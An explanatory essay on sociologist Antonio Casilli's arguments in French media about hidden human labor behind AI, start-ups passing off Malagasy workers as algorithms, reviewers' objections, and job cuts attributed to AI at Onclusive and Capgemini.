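# Antonio Casilli in the French media on AI hype, AI-washing and start-ups

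## Casilli's public role and the argument he set out in 2019

Antonio Casilli (born 1972) is an Italian-born professor of sociology at Télécom Paris, an engineering school in the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. He studies the people who work behind digital services. In French newspapers and on French radio, he argues that much of what companies sell as artificial intelligence (AI) depends on badly paid human work, and that the fear of robots taking everyone's job draws attention away from the people who already do this work.

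His research is based at DiPLab (Digital Platform Labor), a programme on the work behind digital platforms and AI. He lists himself as DiPLab's co-founder on his website's *Who I am* page, which also mentions fieldwork in Africa, Europe, Asia and Latin America. He has also taken the research to television, and Polytechnique Insights' *Antonio Casilli* credits him as an author of documentaries, including one for the public broadcaster France Télévisions in 2025.

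Casilli was a regular commentator on "La Grande Table" and "Place de la Toile" on France Culture, the public cultural radio station. According to his own list of interviews, he also appeared on France Inter, the main public talk station, in July 2022 to discuss the people hidden behind robots. Newspapers asked him about different topics as the subject changed. His list shows that *Le Monde* interviewed him about platform work in November 2021 and that *L'Humanité*, the left-wing daily, ran a large feature on DiPLab's research in December 2022. In June 2023, some months after the release of ChatGPT, *Libération* asked him about "AI anxiety". He draws on the same book in his answers to all these outlets.

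### The argument of *En attendant les robots*

Éditions du Seuil published Casilli's *En attendant les robots* ("Waiting for the Robots"), a book of some 400 pages, in 2019. The title alludes to Beckett's play about a visitor who never comes. Casilli summarized the book's argument on 1 February 2019 for Kareen Janselme of *L'Humanité*, who asked him why work was not going to disappear (*Avec l'intelligence artificielle, le travail devient plus volatil, plus précaire*, Janselme, 2019).

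Casilli's argument starts from machine learning, which is what most people mean by AI. Machine-learning software finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It needs millions of examples, which people have to produce, describe and sort into good and bad. People also have to check what the finished system does. Every "intelligent" product that reaches the market therefore creates demand for trainers and checkers, so human work will increase as such products multiply.

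As this work becomes more common, its conditions get worse. Companies split it into tiny tasks and buy it through platforms that refuse the role of employer. The platforms also avoid calling it work. Casilli told Janselme that Uber speaks of "collaboration" and that Amazon calls the people who do its small online jobs "participants". He thinks this vocabulary serves a purpose, because people who aren't called workers will find it hard to claim the rights that workers won through centuries of struggle. The bad news, he said, is that other humans who are paid less and exploited more will replace those who have jobs today.

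In the interview, Casilli said that full automation is "logically impossible" and made an "intellectual bet" that there would be more and more human work, but that it would be more precarious, more volatile and less protected. He argued that full automation is impossible because AI "as it is structured today" aims only at weak AI, by which he meant systems that at most assist human decisions, such as the voice assistants Siri and Cortana.

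That reason does not show that the thing is logically impossible, because it depends on how AI is structured today, and engineers could build AI differently. It supports the narrower conclusion that the products on sale in 2019 were not about to stop needing people.

Casilli makes a better argument in the book. Besson (2021) quotes it in *En attendant les robots*, a review for the journal *Management international*. Casilli writes that human intelligence is neither a fixed process nor a single thing. He argues that it changes as people take up new practices, so any artificial copy will always need updates that only humans can ever supply. This argument does not depend on weak AI. Even a very capable translation program would become outdated as people coined new words. But the argument shows only that machines must keep up with people, which they might do by taking in what people write and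 say anyway, without anyone labelling it.

Casilli adds in the introduction that certain tasks escape automation because automation itself requires them. This is true of any one system at any one time, but the number of such tasks need not stay the same, because a trained system can label examples for its successor. His bet is stronger than his claim of impossibility, if only because it can be tested against events, in particular the record of job cuts from 2023 to 2026.

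Casilli also had evidence against the job forecasts of the day. In *Numérique* (Berthier, 2019), an interview for the Belgian magazine *Agir par la culture*, he attacks the much-repeated 2013 estimate by the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne that 47% of American jobs were at risk. In Casilli's retelling, those jobs would be gone by 2030. He objects that forecasters confuse a job with the tasks that make it up. A machine may take over some tasks while the job survives, or the work may simply move to somebody else. For example, customers who use a cash dispenser now do part of the bank clerk's work without being paid for it. Besson reports that he also cites official American statistics from 2017, which put productivity gains from automation below 1% on average. That figure counts against the idea that machines were already replacing workers on a large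 scale, but it doesn't measure how many people were labelling data.

### Three families of digital labor

Casilli calls all this activity digital labor, keeping the English term even when he writes in French. It covers activity on digital platforms that is split into small tasks and recorded as data, whether or not it is paid or recognised as work. The Latin *digitus* means finger, and the smallest task is the click of a finger on a mouse. He distinguishes digital labor from *travail numérique*, the skilled work of engineers and managers in technology companies.

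Casilli divides digital labor into three families. On-demand work is the most visible, and his main example is the Uber driver, who carries passengers but also spends hours on the app accepting rides, correcting routes and rating customers. Uber uses the resulting data to set its prices and, Casilli says, to develop self-driving vehicles.

Micro-work consists of very short online tasks, usually paid by the piece. Amazon Mechanical Turk is the oldest and best-known marketplace for it. In *Le digital labor*, a review in the management journal *Gérer & Comprendre*, Pallez (2019) gives the example of a company that has thousands of pages of handwritten archives to sort. It can post the job on the platform, where half a million people transcribe two lines each for a few cents.

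The last family is unpaid activity on social networks. Someone who "likes" an article on Facebook gives the company's software data on their preferences, which helps Facebook choose what to show and sell advertising around it. Casilli counts the click as work because it creates value for the platform. In his 2022 lecture slides, *Automation, fauxtomation, and the future of work*, he summarises the whole scheme in three words: underpaid, micro-paid and unpaid.

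Casilli told Berthier that drivers, micro-workers and Facebook users have in common the production of data. But losing access to the app deprives an Uber driver of an income and a Facebook user only of a pastime, so his claims about poverty and insecurity fit drivers and micro-workers far better than Facebook users.

The book illustrates hidden work with the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century automaton that appeared to play chess while a person concealed behind its useless gears made the moves. Amazon borrowed the name for its platform in 2005, and its founder Jeff Bezos described the service as "artificial AI", as Gibert recalls in *Cannibale machine*, a review for the online journal *La Vie des idées*. In Casilli's version, an engineer stands out front praising the machine while workers in the back room wear themselves out on micro-tasks. The comparison fits only partly, because the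 chess player's spectators did not know about the person inside, while a company that posts a task on Amazon's platform knows that people will do it. Users of the finished product, however, may not know.

Nobody knows how many micro-workers there are. Casilli's team estimated a little over 260,000 in France, and he told Berthier that platforms worldwide declared more than 100 million. The estimates he reports in the book range from 40 million to several hundred million. He reasonably takes this spread as a sign of how well hidden the work is, but it also makes his bet hard to check, because a rise of a few million a year would be too small to detect in a range that wide.

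### Three meanings of AI-washing

Critics of the industry often say "AI-washing", and they use it for practices that call for quite different evidence.

A company may sell ordinary software as AI without using any hidden workers. In February 2019 the British investment fund MMC Ventures reported that 40% of Europe's AI start-ups used no AI in their product. *Le Figaro* and other French outlets repeated the figure, and the technology blog Opinions Libres examined it in *Les startups font-elles de la fausse IA ?* (2019).

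A company may also sell human work as AI, so that customers believe software is doing a task that hidden workers do by hand. This is AI impersonation, and Casilli uses the term "AI-washing" in this sense. His book opens with a French start-up, under the invented name SuggEst, whose "AI" was mostly workers in Madagascar. In *Esperando a los robots*, the book's Spanish edition, Casilli asks whether the firm is an isolated case of "IA washing" or part of a wider habit of concealing labour behind talk of robots. The expression was already in use in 2017, when Opinions Libres' *La sémantique de l'intelligence artificielle* referred to complaints about start-ups' "IA washing". Axios' *The dangers of "AI washing"* (2019) used it both for products that run on "simple statistics" and for products that run on "hidden people".

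More recently, the term has come to cover employers who blame AI for job cuts they are making for other reasons. Zillman (2026) used it in the headline of a *Fortune* article, *'AI-washing' and 'forever layoffs'*, about companies that keep cutting staff while profits rise. Rumage (2026) defines it in *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* as using AI "as a cover for cost-cutting or restructuring". Casilli makes the same accusation in different words. In a handbook chapter, *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Casilli (2025) says that some recent layoffs "blamed on GenAI" (generative AI, which produces text or images) probably come from the pressure on platforms to make a profit. On his website, he files such cases under "job replacement myth".

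Reviewers have used the expression more loosely. Gibert praises the book for leading readers out of "l'IA washing" and hype, but the phrase is Gibert's own and means little more than exaggeration. Casilli does not use the term in the *L'Humanité* interview, where Janselme speaks of the "great bluff" of AI.

Most of Casilli's argument concerns none of the three. A working speech recognition system is real AI even if thousands of micro-workers helped to train it. Its maker may have paid them badly and kept quiet about it, but a start-up that passes off clerks in Antananarivo as an algorithm is lying about what it sells. Evidence of that lie does not show how much labour goes into honest systems, and neither the lie nor the amount of labour shows why a company dismissed its staff.

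### The reviewers' objections

The book was warmly received in France. Pallez considered reading it a matter of public health. Most of the objections came from reviewers who admired it.

The objection that has held up best is in Gibert's review, dated June 2019. In Casilli's model, the humans who label data are the main source of its value. Gibert asks what happens to that model once unsupervised learning, which does without labels, spreads as AI researchers hope. Gibert also asks about systems that learn from data no human made, such as weather records or the movements of animals. The first question soon became a practical one with large language models, which do most of their learning by predicting the next word in ordinary, unlabelled text.

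Casilli replied in the English edition, *Waiting for Robots* (2025). Lamoureux (2025) reports in *Antonio A. Casilli, Waiting for Robots* that Casilli thinks generative AI still needs micro-workers to train the systems, verify their output and sometimes imitate them. For example, language models need checkers to improve their handling of foreign languages and regional accents, and people have stood in for software that was supposed to spot shoplifters on camera. He adds that the most reliable training data are still those organised by users of apps and social networks or annotated by micro-workers.

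The reply defends part of the thesis by showing that labelling and checking continued after unlabelled text became the main raw material. It does not show that the amount of such work grows with the amount of AI, which Casilli predicted in 2019. When he points to the posts and comments used to train a language model, he is relying on the type of digital labor that readers find hardest to accept as work. The reply also does not address Gibert's weather records. Casilli has still not softened his conclusion. In *The myth of automation*, an account of a podcast interview about the English edition, Arets describes AI as permanently dependent on human labour.

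Gibert also thinks that Casilli neglects what users get in return. Facebook users get information, company and attention without paying, and may have a good bargain even after handing over their data. Casilli's book partly answers this. He calls the view that enjoyable activity cannot be work "hedonist" and objects that platforms use tricks to keep people taking part, that their economic interests differ from those of their users, and that the free service relies on badly paid moderators and clickers in poorer countries. He also points to click farms, businesses that pay people to "like" pages, and reasons that if clicking is work there, it is also work when ordinary users do it. Gibert finds this the most decisive of Casilli's arguments.

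It is a decent argument for counting the click as work, just as cooking is work both at home and in a restaurant. But Gibert was asking whether the exchange is a bad one, and work can be well rewarded. Gibert cites Casilli's own figure of $0.008 for a click in India in 2019. At that rate a user would need to click 125 times to be owed a dollar, so the free service does not have to be worth much to cover what the user is owed.

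Besson, a management scholar at the University of Lille, objects more basically that Casilli has picked the wrong target. Casilli concentrates on refuting prophets of the end of work and studies fully digital companies, although most people work elsewhere. In a car factory or an ordinary office, management software and new methods of organising teams are changing jobs in ways that resemble neither click work nor unpaid fun. Besson also finds it inconsistent that Casilli quotes productivity statistics for the whole economy in a book mainly about platforms. Casilli does say in his introduction that traditional firms follow Uber and Amazon in adopting the platform model as they go digital, but Besson argues that much of the change inside these firms has other sources.

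The same review finds the line between on-demand work and social-network activity far from clear, and says the book has so many examples that they take the place of a general account. Casilli can answer the first criticism, because he describes digital labor as a continuum from unpaid through underpaid to flexibly paid activity, so some overlap is to be expected. The second is harder to answer, because a long list of cases proves that hidden work exists in many places but doesn't show how much of the AI industry depends on it.

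Both management reviewers doubt the remedies. Casilli would extend employment rights to platform workers, but he prefers more ambitious measures. Users would own platforms together through cooperatives, and a tax on platforms, based on their number of users in each country, would fund an unconditional basic income. Pallez says these ideas still need to be developed and amount to whole political programmes. Besson asks which social forces could bring them about, and finds no answer in the book. Lamoureux reports that the 2025 English edition welcomes the European law on supply chains, voted in April 2024, as a means of preventing human rights abuses. Legislators are thus one possible answer to Besson's question, though requiring companies to monitor their subcontractors falls far short of giving users ownership of the platforms.

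## Start-ups that sold human work as AI, 2017 to 2023

SuggEst, the start-up from the opening of *En attendant les robots*, sold luxury goods to famous people. *Sujet de colle*, an extract from the book, tells its story through an intern Casilli calls Simon. Simon arrived in 2016, at the end of a business-school master's degree, and Casilli interviewed him in 2017. SuggEst's website promised politicians, footballers and actresses personalised offers from French luxury brands. Machine learning would supposedly infer their tastes from their posts, their friends' photographs and reports of events they had attended.

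Three days into the internship, Simon asked at the coffee machine why the company had no data scientist. One of the founders admitted that nobody had ever developed the technology. The founders had built a platform that forwarded requests to freelancers in Antananarivo, Madagascar. An alert gave these workers a customer's name. They searched social media and web archives by hand, collected texts, photographs, videos and financial transactions, and wrote up the customer's preferences. They sometimes created fake profiles to follow the person. SuggEst combined the results and made its money from the luxury firms. The interns in France, including Simon, did the same work part-time.

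Simon called this false advertising and also disliked how the company gathered its data. The two complaints are connected, because a customer who lets software scan public posts has not agreed to let a stranger follow them under a false name.

### The cost argument

Casilli argues that as long as a crowd of click workers is cheaper than a team of engineers, SuggEst has no economic reason to create the AI it claims to have already. A founder more or less confirmed this, saying that ideally the company would put the AI into production, but demand was so high that it made more sense to improve the platform the subcontractor's workers were using.

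The argument works for a company of a given size. Each handmade profile costs about as much as the last, so the bill rises with the number of customers, while most of the cost of software comes before the first customer arrives. A company that keeps growing should eventually find engineers cheaper, but low Malagasy wages delay that point considerably. Researchers later found that ordinary data workers there mostly earned between 96 and 126 euros a month. At the higher rate, forty workers together earn about 5,000 euros a month, roughly what one engineer costs an employer in Paris.

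Real machine learning also needs this kind of labour. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) puts the price of sorting an image into a category at one or two cents, and of marking every pixel in it at a few dollars. Low wages therefore make genuine AI cheaper to train as well as making fake AI cheaper to run. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Annotating with care for care* mentions annotation tools that the outsourcing company Sama promotes as cutting human effort by 80%. That is a sales claim, but these prices could also fall, and even half that reduction would change a founder's cost calculations.

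The SuggEst story is good evidence that a French start-up could run this way and attract customers. The founder's admission is stronger evidence than an intern's suspicion would be. But readers cannot identify the company or hear its side, and one case does not show how common the practice is. Simon's fellow interns assured him that it was common, but that is hearsay.

Tubaro and her co-authors describe an intern called "S." at a start-up that sold luxury travel recommendations and sent all its work to Madagascar. The account is so similar to Simon's that it is probably the same story with some details altered, and it would be unwise to count it as a second case. They also quote "K.", a Parisian founder who complained about competitors by saying that "Madagascar is the leader in French artificial intelligence".

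### The 40% figure

MMC Ventures' *The State of AI 2019* (2019) was the usual source in 2019 for how often start-ups overstated their use of AI. MMC reviewed 2,830 "purported AI startups" in 13 countries and found evidence of AI "material to a company's value proposition" in 1,580 of them, or 56%, which it rounded to 60%. The other companies might still use AI for something minor. The press release, Barclays' *New research from MMC Ventures identifies ‘the age of the AI entrepreneur’* (2019), used the phrase "little evidence of AI", but newspaper headlines changed "little" to "no".

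MMC's head of research, David Kelnar, told *Forbes* that the team had looked at companies' websites and product documents, and that in 40% of cases it "could find no mention of evidence of AI". TechHQ's *40% of AI startups could be cashing in on hype* repeats the interview, in which Kelnar describes these as companies that people "assume and think" are AI companies. Some of them may never have called themselves AI companies.

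Olivier Ezratty, who writes Opinions Libres, traced the affair to one eight-line paragraph on page 99 of MMC's 151-page report. MMC had not published the list of companies or its criteria for rejecting them. Ezratty also saw the report as advertising for MMC, since 13 of the 14 companies it profiled were British and MMC had invested in half of them.

His best point is that a website's failure to mention AI is weak evidence about the software behind it. Accelerators teach founders to talk about what a product does for the customer and to leave out the technology. Founders may also prefer to hide that they are using standard methods anyone can download.

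Ezratty is less convincing on the French numbers. He notes that MMC counted 217 French AI start-ups while the association France Is AI listed 335, and concludes that MMC's sample was short of French companies. But MMC's national figures add up to 1,580, the number of companies that passed its test, so the 217 exclude any it rejected. Those may be the missing companies. Ezratty's impression is that overselling is far rarer than 40%, especially among start-ups with funding and customers, though he gives no count. He accepts that some very young companies do it.

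Casilli comments on the figure in his 2020 article with Tubaro and Coville. They report the 60% correctly and tease the newspapers for being so eager to stress the other 40%. But they use the story to introduce their discussion of hidden workers, which MMC had not looked for. A company selling ordinary software with no hidden workers would fail MMC's test, while SuggEst, whose website advertised machine learning, might well have passed.

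### Training, checking and impersonation

The same article gives a better way to sort these cases, dividing the work behind AI into preparation, verification and impersonation. It draws on fieldwork in France in 2017 and 2018, including 908 questionnaires filled in by users of the micro-work platform Foule Factory.

Preparation produces the examples from which a model learns. Workers read sentences aloud to train a voice assistant on French speakers, or drew circles around tomatoes in photographs of salads. One worker, an unemployed 25-year-old, did not know what the circled tomatoes were for. The work may be dull and badly paid, but the finished product that customers buy is still software.

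Verification happens once the product is on the market. "J." spent six months listening to recordings, mostly 3 to 15 seconds long, of people talking to a virtual assistant, and correcting the machine's transcriptions. The assistant had already answered these people, and the corrections helped engineers improve it. Its users did not know that J. was listening, which is a serious privacy problem, but the assistant did do what its maker advertised.

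Of these practices, only impersonation, as at SuggEst, makes the basic claim about the product untrue, and even then whether customers are deceived depends on what the seller tells them. Julie Desk, a French start-up, sold an email assistant that arranges meetings. Its founders answered every request themselves for eight months before they had any code. Later the software got 80% of cases right, employees corrected the other 20%, and a person approved every reply before it was sent. The company explained all this on its own blog in 2016.

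Julie Desk falls between checking and impersonation. Tubaro and her colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two is fuzzy when people correct errors in real time. A practical test is what would happen if the workers stopped. J.'s assistant would keep running, Julie Desk would send a wrong reply one time in five, and SuggEst would have nothing to send. Julie Desk also counts against any strong version of the cost argument, because its founders began with human labour and still built the software.

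The article also predicts that impersonation will always be present to some degree, because algorithms will keep failing and people will sometimes be cheaper. A handful of cases cannot establish that this will always be so, and the article itself makes the forecast conditional on AI continuing to rely on statistical learning and investors continuing to pay for it.

### Two products followed to Madagascar

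Unlike the SuggEst story, *The problem with annotation* (Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli, 2023) draws on interviews at both ends of the chain, with 26 data workers and eight employees of French start-ups, mostly conducted in 2021. It follows two products from the office in Paris to the shop or canteen. (Its breakdown of workers by product adds up to 28, perhaps because some worked on both.) All the company names are again invented.

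"Automatik" makes a canteen checkout that photographs a tray, recognises the food and works out the bill. Before a launch, its staff write a guide to the categories, and annotators in Antananarivo mark each item in thousands of pictures. Senior annotators check the labels, then Automatik audits them. Once the terminal is running, the software does the recognising. If it is unsure, it shows the diner three possible dishes to choose from, and a canteen employee steps in if that fails. The annotators are needed again when the canteen changes its menu or buys new plates. Diners were also leaving phones on their trays, so the annotators had to mark those for the system to blur.

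The workers in Madagascar annotate data to prepare the AI and do not secretly do the checkout's job themselves. Customers check the results without pay. The annotation costs Automatik between 1% and 5% of a project's budget, and its chief executive called it "a low-value task". He had nevertheless chosen a regular contractor over Amazon Mechanical Turk because he wanted people who would get to know the work.

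"AIView" sells theft detection to supermarkets and drugstores. According to its publicity, it had nearly 5,000 cameras in more than 100 shops. The company said on its website that an algorithm spotted "gestures associated with theft" in real time and alerted staff by phone. Before the system went live, technicians visited the shop, studied old recordings and chose labels such as "theft" and "suspicious". Annotators in Madagascar then took a course on how shoplifters move.

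The annotators kept watching footage after the launch. Clips of six to eight seconds reached them almost immediately after recording, and they had less than a minute to label each one. They worked in shifts to cover nights and weekends. If an annotator chose "theft", the shop received an alert. One supermarket manager was getting an alert every thirty seconds on the ground floor and asked the start-up to stop flagging shopping bags. The researchers concluded that the annotators were acting as remote security guards and classed this as impersonation.

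The researchers suspect that AIView's algorithm only picked out human figures and left people to judge what those figures were doing. They inferred this from what the annotators told them and did not inspect the software, so it remains uncertain exactly how the work was divided. The annotators also labelled stored videos and reviewed one another's work, which could have helped to train a real detector later. Still, several workers independently described watching live video, which is much firmer evidence than Simon's coffee-machine conversation. A shopkeeper who believed the website would have thought they were paying for software, when people in Antananarivo were watching the shop.

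The article concludes that commercial AI "does not automate service jobs" but moves them down a longer chain of subcontractors. AIView fits that description well. Automatik fits it less well, because its software did recognise most of the food, and the company expected cashiers to become "hospitality workers" who greet diners and serve meals. The researchers did not measure hours worked before and after, so they could not show that the work had only moved. They disclose that a French AI start-up gave money to pay the interviewees, though the results are not flattering to such companies.

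### How the findings reached the public

The team presented its wider research in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. By then it had interviewed 30 people at 22 Parisian companies and 147 at ten Malagasy ones, and collected questionnaires from 296 data workers. Most of the workers were young men, and three quarters had at least some higher education. Their supervisors earned eight to ten times as much. French owners held 26 of the 48 digital-service companies in Madagascar's tax-free zones, and Malagasy owners held nine.

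Unlike the click workers of the 2019 book, who log on from cybercafés and earn a few cents a time, those of these workers who were in the formal economy were generally permanent employees. *Where does AI come from?* (2025), a later study of several countries, explains that home-based micro-work is less common in Madagascar because internet connections are expensive. It also found that data workers' pay was comparable to that in other local outsourcing jobs, such as call centres. But in *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Malagasy workers complain that they cannot save and that their wages are low for the capital, especially for families with young children.

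In *Radio France Spotlights My Research on AI and African Supply Chains*, Casilli (2023) says that he talked on France Inter in December 2023 about "click farms" in Madagascar, where people in precarious conditions spend days and nights training AI. The programme contrasted this with the promise that AI will free up everyone's time. Casilli's own 2020 article had distinguished click farms, which sell likes, from preparation, verification and impersonation, so the term does not fit an office where graduates label canteen trays. The word "training" also does not convey the most striking finding, that some of these people were doing the machine's job.

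### How many workers?

Casilli's team estimated that France has about 260,000 micro-workers. This figure excludes SuggEst's freelancers and AIView's annotators, who worked for French companies from abroad. It therefore doesn't measure how much labour French AI uses, or how much of that labour is passed off as AI.

Estimates of the world total are even less precise. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* put the number of online gig workers at between 154 million and 435 million. The lower figure, close to the 150 million in a *Libération* op-ed on AI policy, comes from website data on registered workers and omits China. The higher figure, equal to 12.5% of the world's labour force, comes from a web survey in 17 countries. It includes "marginal" workers, who do less than ten hours of gig work a week and earn less than a quarter of their income from it. By the survey's estimate, gig work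 was a main activity for 132.5 million people, under a definition that could include someone earning just over a quarter of their income from it.

*Le Monde* quoted Casilli on the report on 15 September 2023. He told the newspaper that the report was important because it showed how fast this work was growing, but he disputed the Bank's claim that it helps bring young people, women and low-skilled workers into the economy. He warned against treating micro-work as a panacea, and compared its risks to those of informal labour in poorer countries. Only the title of his post about the article, *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (Casilli, 2023), seems to challenge the Bank's count. A high count would fit his 2019 prediction that AI would mean more human work.

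There is good reason to doubt that 435 million people work behind AI, because the figure covers all online gig work, including freelancing. A World Bank note on micro-work separates freelance projects, which last days or weeks, from tasks that take seconds or minutes. The 435 million therefore includes designers who find clients on a platform but never label an image. Force Ouvrière (2024), a report by the trade union that had helped to fund DiPLab's French survey, gives about 16 million micro-workers worldwide, less than 4% of the larger figure, and also attributes its number to the World Bank. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, says only that AI systems rely on "millions" of people.

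## Job cuts blamed on AI, 2023 to 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists again asked whether machines would put people out of work. Casilli responded in an April 2023 interview by Laheurte (2023) for the French online magazine LVSL, which a Brazilian site then translated into Portuguese. He said that predictions of the end of work are aimed mainly at investors, who have to follow what Keynes called their "animal spirits". He said they are also aimed at workers, because the threat of a great replacement by robots keeps them in line by treating their work as lacking skill or talent, even though the company needs it. Casilli added that his book's title also alludes to Cavafy's poem "Waiting for the Barbarians", in which the barbarians never arrive.

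Casilli called ChatGPT a fairly classic question-answering system surrounded by an aura of revolution. He saw its release as a marketing operation that got the public to test the product for free. Kenyan workers had been sorting its answers for a dollar an hour.

Casilli also thinks that companies wanting to reduce their wage bill really replace well-paid people with badly paid ones, because they can't dismiss everybody. The amount of work stays the same or grows while the pay for it shrinks. This suggests that any job cut blamed on AI can be checked by finding out who does the work afterwards.

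The argument about discipline is weaker as evidence against automation. A threat works at least as well when it is real, because employees who have seen the software do their job have more reason to keep quiet than those who doubt that it exists. In a later post about robots at fast-food drive-throughs, Casilli called the story of automation "a capitalist scare tactic". Managers may well use it that way, whether or not the robots can take the orders.

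### Onclusive

In September 2023 Onclusive, a French company that monitors the media for some 9,000 customers, planned to cut 217 of its 383 posts in France. Its staff in Courbevoie, near Paris, compiled press articles and wrote summaries for large companies, ministries and the government's information service. On 5 September they received an email from the chief executive, Rob Stone. According to En-Contact's *Onclusive, formerly known as Kantar, is reducing its teams* (2024), Stone wrote of the need "to become more agile and more competitive" by adopting new tools, and did not use the words "job cuts" or "redundancies".

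Other totals circulated, but most are consistent with each other. Eight of the 217 posts were vacant, which leaves 209 people. The company also wanted to change the jobs of 24 others, which brings the total to the labour ministry's maximum of 233 terminations. Eurofound's *Onclusive, Internal restructuring in France* (2023), a factsheet from the EU agency that tracks large restructurings, also counts 23 new posts, for a net loss of 186.

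The company told its works council that software would take over manual tasks such as scanning, cutting and typing in press articles, and that new algorithms would change how it produced analyses and summaries. According to Eurofound, a program called Critical Mentions already helped the monitoring teams find and summarise articles, and would now replace the teams completely.

The unions did not believe this. CFE-CGC, FO and Solidaires issued a joint statement, Solidaires Informatique's *Les salariés ne sont pas des chiens… ni des outils obsolètes !* (2023). The title refers to Stone's comparison of his teams to happy dogs of different breeds. The unions said that management had praised the tools at length without ever showing them, and that the tools were a pretext for making more profit. They believed management had really decided to move the work to Madagascar, where the wage bill would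 be ten times lower and people would act as relays for the machines.

In *Suppression de 217 postes par l'IA chez Onclusive*, the left-wing member of parliament Simonnet (2023) told the labour minister about further doubts from the staff representatives. The representatives thought the tools would be bad at sorting and ranking information, or might not exist at all. They also wondered whether the announcement was meant to help sell the company, which would fit Casilli's point about investors. STG, a Californian investment fund, had bought Onclusive in early 2022.

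The unions' account was not entirely consistent. In the same statement that called the tools a pretext, they also complained that management wanted employees to test them before being laid off. A month later, Solidaires Informatique's *Le combat continue pour le PSE N°2* (2023) described the plan as largely motivated by AI, with offshoring to Madagascar as a further reason. The monitoring teams had apparently been using Critical Mentions already, so it is unlikely that there was no software at all. It is much more likely that the software could not yet do everything management expected and that cheaper workers would do the rest.

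In its reply to Simonnet, the ministry said that the courts judge the economic reason for a redundancy plan, as do labour inspectors when an employer wants to dismiss a protected employee such as a union delegate. The labour administration checks only the procedure and the help offered to staff. It found that Onclusive had given its works council too little information, and on 13 October it sent the company a letter, 17 pages long by the union's count. Onclusive dropped the plan on 19 October and promised a more complete one. The unions had gained three months, but nobody had ruled on whether AI was the real reason for the cuts.

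Casilli publicly joined the dispute on 15 February 2024, at a panel in Paris called "Les Temps Artificiels". Casilli (2024), in *French Company Annouced AI Would “Replace” Its Staff*, says that Solidaires Informatique organised the event, partly to support the struggle against the layoffs. He and Baptiste Delmas, a jurist at the Université Panthéon-Sorbonne, spoke about their ongoing research with the NGO Intérêt à Agir on how companies use AI to manage staff and restrict union action. They discussed Onclusive's "potential connections" to subcontractors in low-income countries, and legal disputes against companies that pass off the work of underpaid subcontractors as automation.

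Simonnet cites press reports that Onclusive was already subcontracting some of its work to much cheaper staff in Madagascar and Morocco. These reports don't establish that the work of the people dismissed in Courbevoie also went there, and neither union statement gives a contract or a headcount in Antananarivo. The suspicion that the work moved there is plausible because Casilli's fieldwork for *The problem with annotation* found a French start-up using Malagasy workers in place of its advertised algorithm, although that was a different company with a different product.

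The second plan went through in early 2024. Worldcrunch reports that Onclusive dismissed 146 people on economic grounds and transferred 53 to other jobs in the company, while about a dozen left voluntarily and a few retired. The company said it had gone beyond its legal obligations in helping them find new work. Sylvain Le Quéré, a former union representative who lost his job, said, "They made cuts and that's it." He thought the staff could have supported a plan if management had discussed it with them first.

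Onclusive also changed the legal grounds for the dismissals. French law lets a company that is not in financial difficulty dismiss people because of "technological mutations" or to safeguard its competitiveness. Onclusive's first draft cited technology and its later one cited competitiveness. Mathieu Vallens, a labour lawyer, told Worldcrunch that an employer who cites technology must show that AI truly improves the company's performance and suits its business. After the change, Onclusive no longer had to show this. The change is the best evidence in the case that its AI was not ready, though a cautious lawyer might have recommended it even if the software worked well.

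### Capgemini

On 20 January 2026 Capgemini, a French digital services company with about 35,000 employees in France, announced it would cut 2,409 posts there. Nine days later *L'Humanité* published an interview with Casilli by the journalist Pierric Marissal. Casilli announced the interview on his website in *When AI Becomes the Excuse* (2026), which is tagged "Capgemini", so the company was presumably one of his examples.

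The word "excuse" does not fit Capgemini well, because the company did not use AI to hide its weak demand. Eurofound's *Capgemini, Internal restructuring in France* (2026) reports that management gave AI as one reason for the cuts and a fall in its French business as another. Capgemini depends on manufacturers, and the car industry in particular was doing badly. The cuts were also to come from voluntary departures and 600 moves to other jobs inside the company, which is very different from the email that Onclusive's staff received.

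The CGT union pointed to Capgemini's good results, which would make weak demand a poor reason for the cuts as well. It also said that the company had chosen voluntary departures to avoid a formal redundancy plan and its costs. Some employees said they were pressured to accept assignments far from their families, which their contracts did not allow them to refuse. If these accounts are typical, calling the departures voluntary is more misleading than attributing them to AI.

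Capgemini was also recruiting abroad. Sharma (2026), in *Capgemini is Hiring 45,000 AI Experts in India While Downsizing in France*, compares the French cuts with a plan to hire up to 45,000 people in India with skills in AI and cloud computing. This figure doesn't show how much the Indian workforce will grow, because a company with some 355,000 employees has to replace many leavers every year. It also doesn't show whether anyone in India will take over a French colleague's work, although nearly nineteen hires there for every post lost in France looks like an example of Casilli's thesis. The plan does make it hard to argue that Capgemini needs far fewer people because of AI.

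Capgemini also sells AI to other companies, so its claim that AI is changing its own workforce is partly advertising. In June 2026 its innovation chief, Pascal Brier, told Euronews (2026) that "not everybody will win with AI". The company has called 2026 its "year of truth", in which it must show that AI can work across a whole enterprise. If it still had to show this in June, AI had probably not made 2,409 people redundant by January. Managers may have cut jobs in advance because of what they expected AI to do.

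### Does the work move or disappear?

In August 2025, Casilli wrote more generally that "AI itself doesn't replace workers" (*Young Workers Haven’t Been Replaced by AI*). He argued that executives eliminate jobs, then hire the same people back as insecure contractors and use AI to justify it.

Part of this is true of any technology, since a manager always has to make the decision to dismiss workers. The claim that people go on doing the work on worse terms is the part worth testing.

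Casilli was replying to a study of American payrolls by three Stanford economists, which had found that employment of young people was falling in jobs exposed to AI. He repeated his old objection about confusing jobs with tasks, adding that someone who asks a chatbot to translate a text is not necessarily a translator. He also noted that the first author, Erik Brynjolfsson, runs a business that sells a task-based approach to measuring AI's impact, and that some of the data came from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. His own hypothesis was that the missing workers, aged 22 to 25, had become freelancers and so moved "from payroll records to accounts payable".

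The economists have since updated their study with data to June 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do, and compares the more exposed occupations with the less exposed.

Their overall result supports Casilli's position, since it shows no sign of mass replacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

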